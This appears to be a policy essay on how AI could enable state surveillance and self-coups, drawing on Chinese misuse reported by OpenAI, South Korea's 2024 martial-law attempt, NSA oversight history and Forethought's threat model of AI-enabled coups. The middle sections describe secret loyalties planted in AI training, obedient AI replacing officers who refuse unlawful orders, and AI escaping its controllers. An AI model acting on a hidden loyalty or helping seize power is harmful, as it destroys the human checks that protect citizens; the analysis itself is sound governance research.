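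Some of the best evidence on China comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users ask ChatGPT to do. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for calls for protests in Western countries against China. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help planning a system that would use travel bookings and police records to track Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk".

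OpenAI's records are strong evidence of what these users wanted, but weaker evidence of who they were or whether anyone built the systems. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. The files suggested a link to Chinese censorship but did not identify the agency or company behind them.

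In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had kept notes in ChatGPT about a campaign against critics abroad. The notes described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If the notes are accurate, the campaign still needed a large workforce.

OpenAI found all this only because the users relied on an American company's servers. A government running its own model would not leave a record with an outside company.

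### What a general agent would add

Governments could already collect far more data than they could read. Suppose, with invented figures, that a phone contains 50,000 messages and an officer can read 2,000 a day. One phone would take an officer 25 working days, and 578 phones would take about 66 officers a year. Reading a million phones in a year would take about 114,000 officers, more than the roughly 91,000 full-time staff of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, in 1989. If an AI system could read a phone for $5, reading a million would cost $5 million.

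Tool AI is enough for that saving, and most proposed bans would leave it legal for everyone. A general agent could also do the work before and after the reading. General Piotr Pytel, a former head of Polish military counter-intelligence, told the European Parliament's delegation that the operation against Brejza began with a political decision and continued with planning, collection, analysis and manipulation.

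| Stage | Who did it in 2019 | What an obedient agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Senior politicians, according to Pytel | Rank thousands of critics by how much trouble they might cause |
| Getting approval | Officers, a prosecutor and a judge | Write persuasive applications faster than a court can check them |
| Collecting messages | CBA operators, with NSO's server | Find its own way into phones |
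| Analysis | Officers | Read everything and look for anything embarrassing |
| Manipulation and publicity | Whoever altered the texts, and television staff | Forge messages and spread them through fake accounts |

Human staff can testify as well as refuse orders, and by December 2026 Polish prosecutors had questioned 236 witnesses. An operation run by AI agents would leave far fewer people to question, but it could leave detailed logs. These might be better evidence than human memory, provided someone outside the agency held a copy the agency could not alter.

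An agent could also help a court by reading the full case file behind each application, comparing it with the summary and warning the judge about missing facts. But if only the executive may lawfully run such agents, the judge would have to borrow one from the government that filed the application.

The same problem would affect groups like Citizen Lab, whose researchers could examine infected phones because they had the skills and could lawfully use the necessary tools. A ban that kept autonomous general AI from universities and charities would leave such groups investigating a government's AI agents with weaker tools, while the government could use those agents to hide the traces.

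## South Korea's failed martial law and what obedient AI would change

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. Yoon already held office lawfully, so this was an attempted self-coup. It collapsed in about six hours, partly because many of the people he relied on delayed or ignored their orders. Obedient AI could take over some of those people's jobs.

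### The night of 3 December

- **22:27.** Yoon declares martial law on live television and blames "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea.
- **About 22:50.** Police close the gates of the National Assembly. They let members and staff through again from 23:06 to 23:37.
- **23:00.** A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* records.
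- **About 23:50.** Special forces land by helicopter in the Assembly's grounds.
- **About 00:35.** Soldiers break windows and enter the main building.
- **Just after 01:00.** All 190 members present vote to end martial law.
- **About 04:30.** Yoon announces on television that he will lift it.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demands it, so the motion needed 151 votes. It received 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party. If soldiers and police had kept another 40 members out, the motion would have failed.

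Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police in the whole operation. Some soldiers went to the National Election Commission. Yoon later justified martial law with unsupported claims of election fraud, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute.

### What officers say they were told to do

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, told the Constitutional Court in February 2025 that Yoon had phoned him at about 12:30 a.m. By his account, Yoon said the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak understood him to mean the lawmakers, and his troops did not do it. Yoon denied giving such an order and said the soldiers were there to keep the peace.

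Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the command that defends the capital, testified that his superior had also ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly. Cho told the reinforcements behind him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified at Yoon's criminal trial that he had not carried out a similar order. He said he was not loyal to any person, repeating a line that had made Yoon famous as a prosecutor.

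Officials also held back. Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that the military's counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, read him a list of politicians and other people and asked for help finding them. Hong did not help. The head of the fire service testified that the interior minister had phoned him about cutting power and water to news organisations. The fire service did not cut either. Counterintelligence officers were sent to seize election servers, but their own lawyers told them this would be illegal, and some of the officers waited in convenience stores.

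GIGA describes notable cases of passive resistance but says that significant parts of the deployed units complied. Police closed the gates, special forces broke into the Assembly, and other troops took control of the election commission's buildings. Yoon had improved his chances by putting alumni of his high school in key security posts.

### Bad planning or reluctant soldiers?

Bad planning and refusal are hard to separate, as the helicopters' late arrival shows. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose staff controlled the restricted airspace over central Seoul, testified that he held up clearance for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flights were for. He was following procedure, and a better plan would have dealt with the procedure in advance. But that would have meant telling his unit, and anyone told could have leaked the plan or refused to take part. Some of the bad planning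 probably happened because the planners expected people to refuse.

Yoon also made mistakes that had less to do with secrecy. He went on television before his troops were in position. Phones and broadcasters kept working, so the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, could livestream his journey to the Assembly and ask citizens to come and defend it. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, in Asia Times, found it very unusual that Yoon seemed to have lined up no support among his own party's leaders.

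Bad planning explains how so many members got into the building, but not why they had time to vote. Special forces were inside for nearly half an hour before the vote, facing staff with fire extinguishers and furniture barricades. GIGA gives most of the credit to civilians who blocked the soldiers. Those civilians deserve it, but an unarmed crowd can only block special forces who are unwilling to hurt people. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both the citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders.

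Kwak's testimony should be treated with caution, because he faced criminal charges and had good reason to describe himself as reluctant. Cho had less reason to do so, since prosecutors called him as a witness and did not charge him. The attempt also came close enough to succeeding that both factors may have been needed to stop it. GIGA thinks that a "less amateurish attempt" might have succeeded, and *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the country's democracy barely survived.

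### The verdicts up to December 2026

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges found that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, got 30 years and the national police chief got 12.

Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. In explaining their sentence, the judges said that the plan did not look very meticulous and that Yoon had tried to limit the use of physical force, according to 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*. If Kwak and Cho are telling the truth, much of that restraint came from the officers. Yoon also cites it in his appeal, telling the court that his troops had used no violence against citizens or lawmakers and that he had never ordered any. The appeals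 court will rule on 26 January 2027.

Yoon's only final conviction so far is for lesser offences. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly because he had denied Cabinet members their right to deliberate. According to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026), he called 11 of them to his office shortly before the martial law broadcast, and several testified that he simply informed them of his decision. Nine others were invited too late or not at all.

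On 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave Yoon another 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea. The court found that he wanted to provoke an attack as a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The purpose of an order to empty a parliament is obvious, but an order to fly a drone across a hostile border can look like ordinary military work, and people can't refuse to help with a plot if they can't tell they are part of one.

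The case of Han Duck-soo, the prime minister at the time, may also affect what happens to officials who go along with a self-coup. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, and an appeals court cut this to 15. In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that prosecutors must strictly prove that he intended to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. If AI systems did the work of ministers and officials, courts would have fewer people's intentions to examine. Prosecutors would need a record of what the leader had told the systems to do.

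### How often self-coups succeed

Yoon's failure was unusual. Chin and Wright have recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including failed attempts, and say that more than four in five succeeded, so at most nine failed. Like Yoon's, most of those failures happened when military and party elites deserted the leader.

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, identified 31 self-coups in all kinds of countries. In dictatorships 18 of 21 succeeded, but in presidential democracies only two of seven did. They conclude that military support separates the successes from the failures. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, drew on eight datasets, found large discrepancies between them, and arrived at 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The counts probably differ mostly because of definitions, since an elected president may govern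 a country that another researcher already classes as a dictatorship.

Chin and Wright add that about a third of their cases, roughly 15, happened in the past decade. That is about 1.5 attempts a year among the world's 100 or so democracies. Long-established democracies face a lower risk, though both research teams count Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 American election as a failed attempt.

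The table uses that rate to show what obedient AI might change. The 95% success rate with AI and the doubling of attempts are invented.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of an attempt | Share that succeed | Yearly chance of a successful self-coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright's success rate | 1.5% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues' rate for presidential democracies | 1.5% | 29% | 0.4% |
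| Obedient AI raises the success rate | 1.5% | 95% | 1.4% |
| Obedient AI also doubles the number of attempts | 3% | 95% | 2.9% |

If Chin and Wright's figure is the better guide, refusal rarely stops a self-coup once it has started, and obedient AI could not raise the success rate much further. Refusal would then protect democracies mainly by deterring leaders who expect it, so the main danger of obedient AI would be that more leaders try. If the lower figure is right for countries like the United States and South Korea, refusal defeats most attempts, and losing it would more than triple the risk of a successful self-coup even if no more leaders tried.

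### Forethought's three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson discusses the argument, and how people stage coups without AI, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). Seizing power today requires the cooperation of many people, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could remove that need.

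A leader could use AI systems that obey only him to replace staff who might refuse orders. Forethought expects military competition to push governments to automate even if they are cautious at first, because an army that kept humans in every role might be slower than its rivals.

A government could replace human personnel with obedient AI without an exemption from the ban, but an exemption would make this easier. The government would write the AI's specifications, and Parliament might have to rely on human staff and tool AI to oversee automated ministries.

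Someone with enough access to the training process could also plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, that system could pass the loyalty on to the next generation.

Under an exemption, officials in the state's AI programme could plant a hidden loyalty in the system, as could contractors. A president might not even need to hide the loyalty from the engineers, who might consider it proper if the programme described obedience to the president as respect for the chain of command. A company would face a scandal if its product put its chief executive's wishes above the law, but the public would not know about such a loyalty in a classified programme.

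The third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A small group could use them to plan, persuade people, break into computers or develop weapons long before anyone else had comparable help. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that developers may use their most capable systems internally first, and perhaps never release them. This could let a developer accumulate power without outsiders noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They write about companies but say many of the concerns would remain if companies merged with government projects.

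An exemption has its most direct effect here because it gives the state exclusive access by law. In an open market, the leading laboratory might stay ahead for a few months, but under a well-enforced ban, a state programme could stay ahead of everyone else in the country for as long as the ban lasted. A plot would be hard to hide if ten thousand officials in rival agencies could use the system, but the government would probably restrict access to protect it from theft.

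### The same night with obedient systems

| Step in South Korea | What people did | What an obedient AI system could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A small circle kept the plan from most of the people who would carry it out | The circle could have planned in more detail without telling anyone else |
| Clearing the helicopters | Airspace officers waited about 40 minutes for an explanation | The system could have approved the flights as soon as the order came |
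| Closing the Assembly | Police let members in for about half an hour | It could have applied the same order at every gate, though officers would still have had to enforce it |
| Finding politicians | An intelligence official ignored the request | It could have searched for them at once |
| Silencing the press | The fire service cut no power or water | It could have cut them off if it ran the utilities |
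| Seizing election data | Officers listened to their lawyers and stalled | It could have copied the data if it had access to the network |
| Emptying the chamber | Commanders did not carry out the order | Very little, without robots able to do it |
| Resisting Yoon's arrest in January 2025 | Guards blocked the first attempt, but most stood aside at the second | Very little, for the same reason |

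Software could have replaced people at most of these steps, but not at the doors of the chamber. Replacing them elsewhere might still have been enough for martial law to succeed. If the helicopters had received clearance at once, the soldiers would have landed soon after 23:00, when far fewer members were inside, and might have held an almost empty building without dragging anyone out. Most soldiers would find that easier to justify to themselves, so automating an airspace office could also have weakened the check that soldiers provided.

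The Assembly also won because it was fast. Its members took a little over two and a half hours to reach the building, form a quorum and vote, and could hardly have done it much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that AI may speed up technology enormously while people and institutions keep to their old pace. A self-coup that took 20 minutes would leave a parliament no time to meet.

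AI could also have helped the National Assembly. It could have alerted every member within seconds, found routes past the police and drafted the resolution to lift martial law. Most bans would allow a tool that could do all of this. But if only the executive could lawfully run autonomous general AI, the Assembly's systems would have been weaker than the president's.

### From company heads to heads of state

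Forethought worries about the leaders of AI companies as well as presidents. A chief executive with a secretly loyal AI system could, in principle, seize power from an elected government. An effective ban would reduce that danger, because the company could no longer lawfully build the system for itself. A ban that exempts the state therefore has an advantage over an open market that is easy to overlook if one starts from the Korean case.

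A head of state starts much closer to seizing power than a company's chief executive does. A chief executive would have to defeat or win over the army, and people would see his orders to soldiers as absurd. Yoon already commanded the army, and his orders looked official and came through the usual channels. South Korea's constitution also lets a president declare martial law. His main problem was that the people below him could refuse his orders, and obedient AI would remove that problem.

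Heads of state face checks that company heads do not. The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after the declaration, the Constitutional Court removed him, and voters chose his rival. But these checks depended on other people accepting the decisions. When investigators first came to arrest Yoon, his guards kept them out. The investigators succeeded twelve days later because most of the guards no longer wanted to fight for him. If a president's guards never changed their minds, a court might be unable to enforce its judgment against him.

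If a contractor builds the exempt programme's systems, both dangers remain, and the company head and the president could also work together.

### How well the argument holds up

A coup could come from a field of several capable private laboratories as well as from a single state programme. A president could hire whichever laboratory was most willing, and each additional chief executive is another person who might attempt a coup. Forethought accepts that companies can be a source of coups, but thinks that several developers can check one another, and recommends that governments buy critical systems from more than one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly supports giving many parties access to frontier AI. Developers can check one another only if none of them gets far ahead.

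The need for physical force is a better objection for now. Yoon's operation needed thousands of soldiers and police, and no army is known to have robots that could clear a parliament full of people. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters prevented other forces from intervening, so a leader would not need to automate the whole army. Plotters often win by convincing everyone else that they have already won. AI could help them do this by forging messages and controlling communications, and soldiers who saw the forgeries might obey without knowing what they were helping to do. Even so, the several hundred human soldiers a leader might still need could refuse, so this check will probably last until military robots are common.

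AI systems could refuse unlawful orders if developers trained them to. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A state that ran its own AI programme could leave out such a rule.

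Replacing many commanders with copies of one AI model could also make a refusal less likely, even if the model is no more obedient than the average commander. Suppose a self-coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten copies of a model with the same 90% chance of obeying took their place, the copies would tend to make the same decision, so the chance that all ten obey would be close to 90%. This example exaggerates the difference, because real commanders influence one another and Yoon chose some of his for their loyalty.

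The same property could make AI a far better safeguard than people. If developers trained the model to refuse such orders 99% of the time, the plot would have about a 1% chance of succeeding. A leader could not use promotions or pressure to win over the copies one by one, and would have to change the model instead. Whoever controls the training of the exempt programme's systems could therefore remove every refusal at once, which Yoon could not do with his officers.

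An AI system would also have to judge what is lawful, sometimes within minutes. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's declaration, so a system that waited for a court could not have helped that night. Some orders were much easier to judge. The constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law, so a system given the text could have recognised that an order to drag members out before they voted was unlawful. An order to clear a helicopter for take-off might have been harder to judge.

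A ban might also keep everyone's systems too weak for any of this, which is a good argument for a ban that binds the state. With an exemption, the argument depends on whether the state programme can make progress without the private investment that paid for today's models. Progress might be slow, which would give a would-be autocrat less to work with. But replacing an airspace officer does not require superintelligence, and the advantage of exclusive access depends more on how far the government's systems are ahead of everyone else's than on how capable they are. If a ban held everyone else to narrow tools, a fairly modest general agent could give the government a large advantage.

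All three routes assume that the AI would do what the leader wants, and Aguirre doubts that it would. A LessWrong commenter discussing Forethought's argument pointed out that a leader attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If he replaced officers because they might refuse his orders, he would also lose the people who might have noticed that the AI had stopped following those orders.

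## Oversight of the National Security Agency: how a democracy supervises secret programmes

When Yoon's officers refused their orders, anyone with a television could see what he was doing. Legislators and judges who supervise a secret programme, by contrast, usually know only what its operators tell them. The longest record of how well such supervision works comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and has repeatedly collected Americans' communications too.

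### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. In *A Look Back … The Church Committee Meets*, the CIA describes the investigation as a response to "a raft of media allegations of wrongdoing".

According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the NSA and its predecessors obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies between 1947 and 1975. The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and intercepted one to Richard Nixon while he was running for president. The FBI at one point had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It also spent more than 25 years looking for Communist links in the NAACP, a civil rights organisation,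 although a report from the first year found that the group tended to avoid Communists.

Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon accepted political intelligence from these agencies. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check its files on his 1964 opponent's staff. A former official told the committee that such work spreads from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the other candidate's bumper sticker.

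The Church Committee blamed all three branches of government. The executive had set no clear limits, Congress had seldom asked what its money paid for, and few cases had reached the courts. President Ford wanted the committee to release only a summary of its findings. The committee published six volumes instead, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

### Who sees what, and who can stop it

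The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires a court order for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether to grant these orders. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they meet in secret and usually hear only the government.

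Inspectors general investigate from inside the agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress added the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has five seats and reviews counter-terrorism programmes.

| Body | What it sees | Can it stop a programme? | Can it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Classified briefings and documents, though the White House sometimes briefs only the leaders | Only if the rest of Congress agrees to change the law or the budget | Yes, but if the president objects, the full chamber decides |
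| Surveillance court | What the government files | Yes, by refusing or limiting its approval | Only after the executive declassifies a ruling |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's records and staff | No | Yes, in unclassified reports |
| Privacy board | Classified records of the programmes it reviews | No | Yes, in reports from which agencies have removed secrets |

The court is the only one of these bodies that can halt a programme by itself, and it can do so only if the government brings the programme to it. Individual members of Congress can reveal a secret on the floor without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what they say there. But a member who did so could lose a committee seat and the access that comes with it, so members who object usually hint instead.

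### The warrantless programme of 2001

After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised electronic surveillance to prevent terrorism inside the United States, as PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) recounts. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails with one end in the country, without the court orders FISA required. It also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet traffic in bulk.

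Several overseers officially knew about the programme. The White House told the presiding judge of the surveillance court but not the other ten judges. It briefed a few congressional leaders, who could not bring staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not show the letter to a typist. He said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The NSA's inspector general learned of the programme only in August 2002, ten months after it began. One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions supporting its legality, and the White House would not let the NSA's own lawyers read them.

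The first serious challenge came from Yoo's successors. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded that he could not defend parts of the programme, above all the bulk collection of internet records. In March 2004, with Attorney General John Ashcroft in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the programme's renewal. On 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but Ashcroft also refused.

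Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey and other senior officials, including the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. After meeting Comey and Mueller, Bush agreed to changes, and the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk later that month. It started again in July, after the surveillance court's presiding judge approved the collection under a different legal theory. The threatened resignations changed the programme's legal basis more than they reduced what the NSA collected.

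Voters knew nothing of this when they re-elected Bush that November. The *New York Times* had the story in 2004 but held it for about a year, partly at the government's request, before publishing it in December 2005. One of its sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer. Congress responded with a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008. The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA, which authorised a version of the surveillance, and gave the phone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

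### Phone records under Section 215

The bulk collection of phone records continued under another law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the surveillance court accepted that nearly all Americans' call records could be relevant, because the NSA might need to search them for links to a suspect. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Judges renewed the order about every 90 days, but none wrote a full opinion explaining why it was lawful until August 2013.

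The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had allowed the NSA to search its bulk phone records only for numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The NSA said that nobody there had understood the whole system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical part of the court's safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the agency get the court's approval before most searches.

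Walton's order is good evidence that a secret court can restrain an intelligence agency. But the court had been renewing the programme for more than two years based on false descriptions, and it learned that they were false from the government. Its judges had no engineers who could have examined the NSA's computers.

Some members of the intelligence committees knew about the collection and disliked it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say why without revealing a secret. Three months later the *Guardian* published a court order addressed to the phone company Verizon. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order.

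The leak also made it possible to challenge the programme in the ordinary courts. People who suspect secret surveillance usually can't sue, because they can't prove that it affected them. Once the Verizon order was public, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme.

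In 2013 the NSA's director said that its surveillance programmes had helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. The privacy board examined the results of the phone records programme, including classified ones. In January 2014 it reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, according to Courthouse News. The board also thought that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation", according to the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*. Two of its five members dissented from the legal finding. One of them, Elisebeth Collins Cook, argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because the records also helped investigators to rule out leads.

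The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a suspect. The Act also directed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to hear independent lawyers on important questions, and the executive to review the court's significant rulings for release. The NSA abandoned the smaller programme in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that it had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

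### FBI searches under Section 702

Unlike an ordinary FISA order, Section 702 lets the NSA make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The surveillance court approves the procedures once a year but not the individual targets. When a target writes to an American, the NSA gets those messages too.

The FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets and can search that data for an American's name or email address. It has searched for people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). One improper search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to a surveillance court ruling released in May 2023.

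The table gives PCLOB's figures for the FBI's searches for Americans, whether proper or not. From 2022 on, each reporting year starts in December of the previous year.

| Period | Searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | Agents' searches included Section 702 data unless they opted out |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Agents had to opt in, and lawyers had to approve large batches |
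| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches for political, religious and media figures needed approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | From September, agents had to write down a reason before searching |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a new law required approval and an audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The new rules applied all year |

The first row exaggerates the improvement, because nearly all of those searches came from a few large batches that one user ran to find possible victims of Russian hacking. The number still fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025. In the first year of the new law, Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the searches they reviewed followed the rules. At that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have been improper.

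The auditors could review only the searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that agents had been using a "filtering" tool to pick Americans' messages out of existing search results, without the required approval, count or audit. The department shut the tool down in early 2025. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the surveillance court ruled in March 2026 that the FBI had been using a similar tool, and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, concludes that the published counts for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. PCLOB's staff thought the privacy risk from the FBI's first tool was probably minimal, because agents had usually already retrieved most of the messages with a broader search. The staff may be right about how little extra the agents saw, but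 auditors still couldn't tell whose messages the agents were looking for.

FBI searches for political, religious and media figures, or their organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and better training, though it had not formally studied the reasons. Searches for politicians and journalists need approval from the deputy director, who answers to a director whom the president can dismiss.

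### An empty board and a secret ruling

In 2023 the privacy board's three Democratic members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches of surveillance data for information about Americans, and its two Republican members disagreed. In January 2025 President Trump removed all three Democrats, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left one member, Beth Williams, who had opposed the recommendation. Judge Walton, who had restricted the phone records programme in 2009, ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling. The nuclear safety board also lost its quorum in January 2025.

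In April 2026 the board's staff published a detailed report that praised Section 702's value and the FBI's compliance. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the findings made "a strong case for reauthorizing the provision". The staff acknowledged that the evidence on the 2024 reforms was still limited. No quorum of the board voted on the report, and the staff analysed court-approved procedures only up to 2025, so the report did not settle the questions raised by the March ruling.

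Congress had to renew Section 702 by 20 April. It passed two short extensions, and the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined Democrats against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected another short extension on 11 June, and the law expired the next day for the first time since 2008.

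Privacy was only part of the reason. Republicans such as Thomas Massie wanted a warrant requirement, but many Democrats objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as temporary head of national intelligence. Trump then said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

The surveillance has continued anyway. The court renewed its approval in March, and orders in force at the time of the lapse remain valid until they expire, so the NSA can collect until 17 March 2027. Nobody has tested this in court since the lapse, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the surveillance court upheld a similar arrangement in 2008. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that in November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two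 intelligence committees were pushing for a renewal before the new Congress took office. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026).

Congress held its votes while the March ruling was still secret. Wyden (2026) told other senators that the ruling described "serious abuses", and put the details in a classified letter that they could read in a secure room. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for the ruling to be published by mid-May, but the administration did not do so. It also missed a legal deadline in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). In late October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque,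 2026) was still accusing the government of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

### Audits or leaks

The best evidence for official oversight comes from Section 702. Justice Department auditors found many of the FBI's improper searches without a leak and reported them to the court. The court demanded changes, and Congress later wrote many of the FBI's reforms into law. In October 2025 the department's inspector general found that the widespread improper searches appeared to have stopped, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), but that finding relied on reports from the FBI and the department itself.

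The earlier programmes came to light largely through leaks and press reports. Congress investigated the telegram collection only after it had run for 28 years and newspapers had reported other abuses. A newspaper revealed the warrantless programme to the public after four years. The government confirmed the bulk collection of phone records only after Snowden's leak, nearly 12 years after the collection began. Snowden's disclosures also contributed to the openness that helped to correct Section 702, because the law Congress passed after them required court rulings to be reviewed for release.

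The official bodies have done fairly well at checking whether staff follow the rules of publicly known programmes, but badly when the executive secretly reinterpreted the law, because the few people who knew could not argue about it in public. Wyden has warned that several administrations have relied on another secret interpretation of Section 702. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center as saying that his earlier warnings of this kind proved right.

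The public record could understate what the overseers achieved, since a programme they stopped quietly might never become known. Comey's refusal stayed secret for almost two years, and he described the hospital visit in public only in 2007. The record also leaves out abuses that nobody discovered. Leaks are a poor substitute for oversight. Snowden took many documents about lawful spying on foreign targets along with those about Americans, and he alone decided which journalists should have them. Tamm spent years under criminal investigation, and a democracy can't count on someone being willing to risk that each time.

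### What the overseers needed

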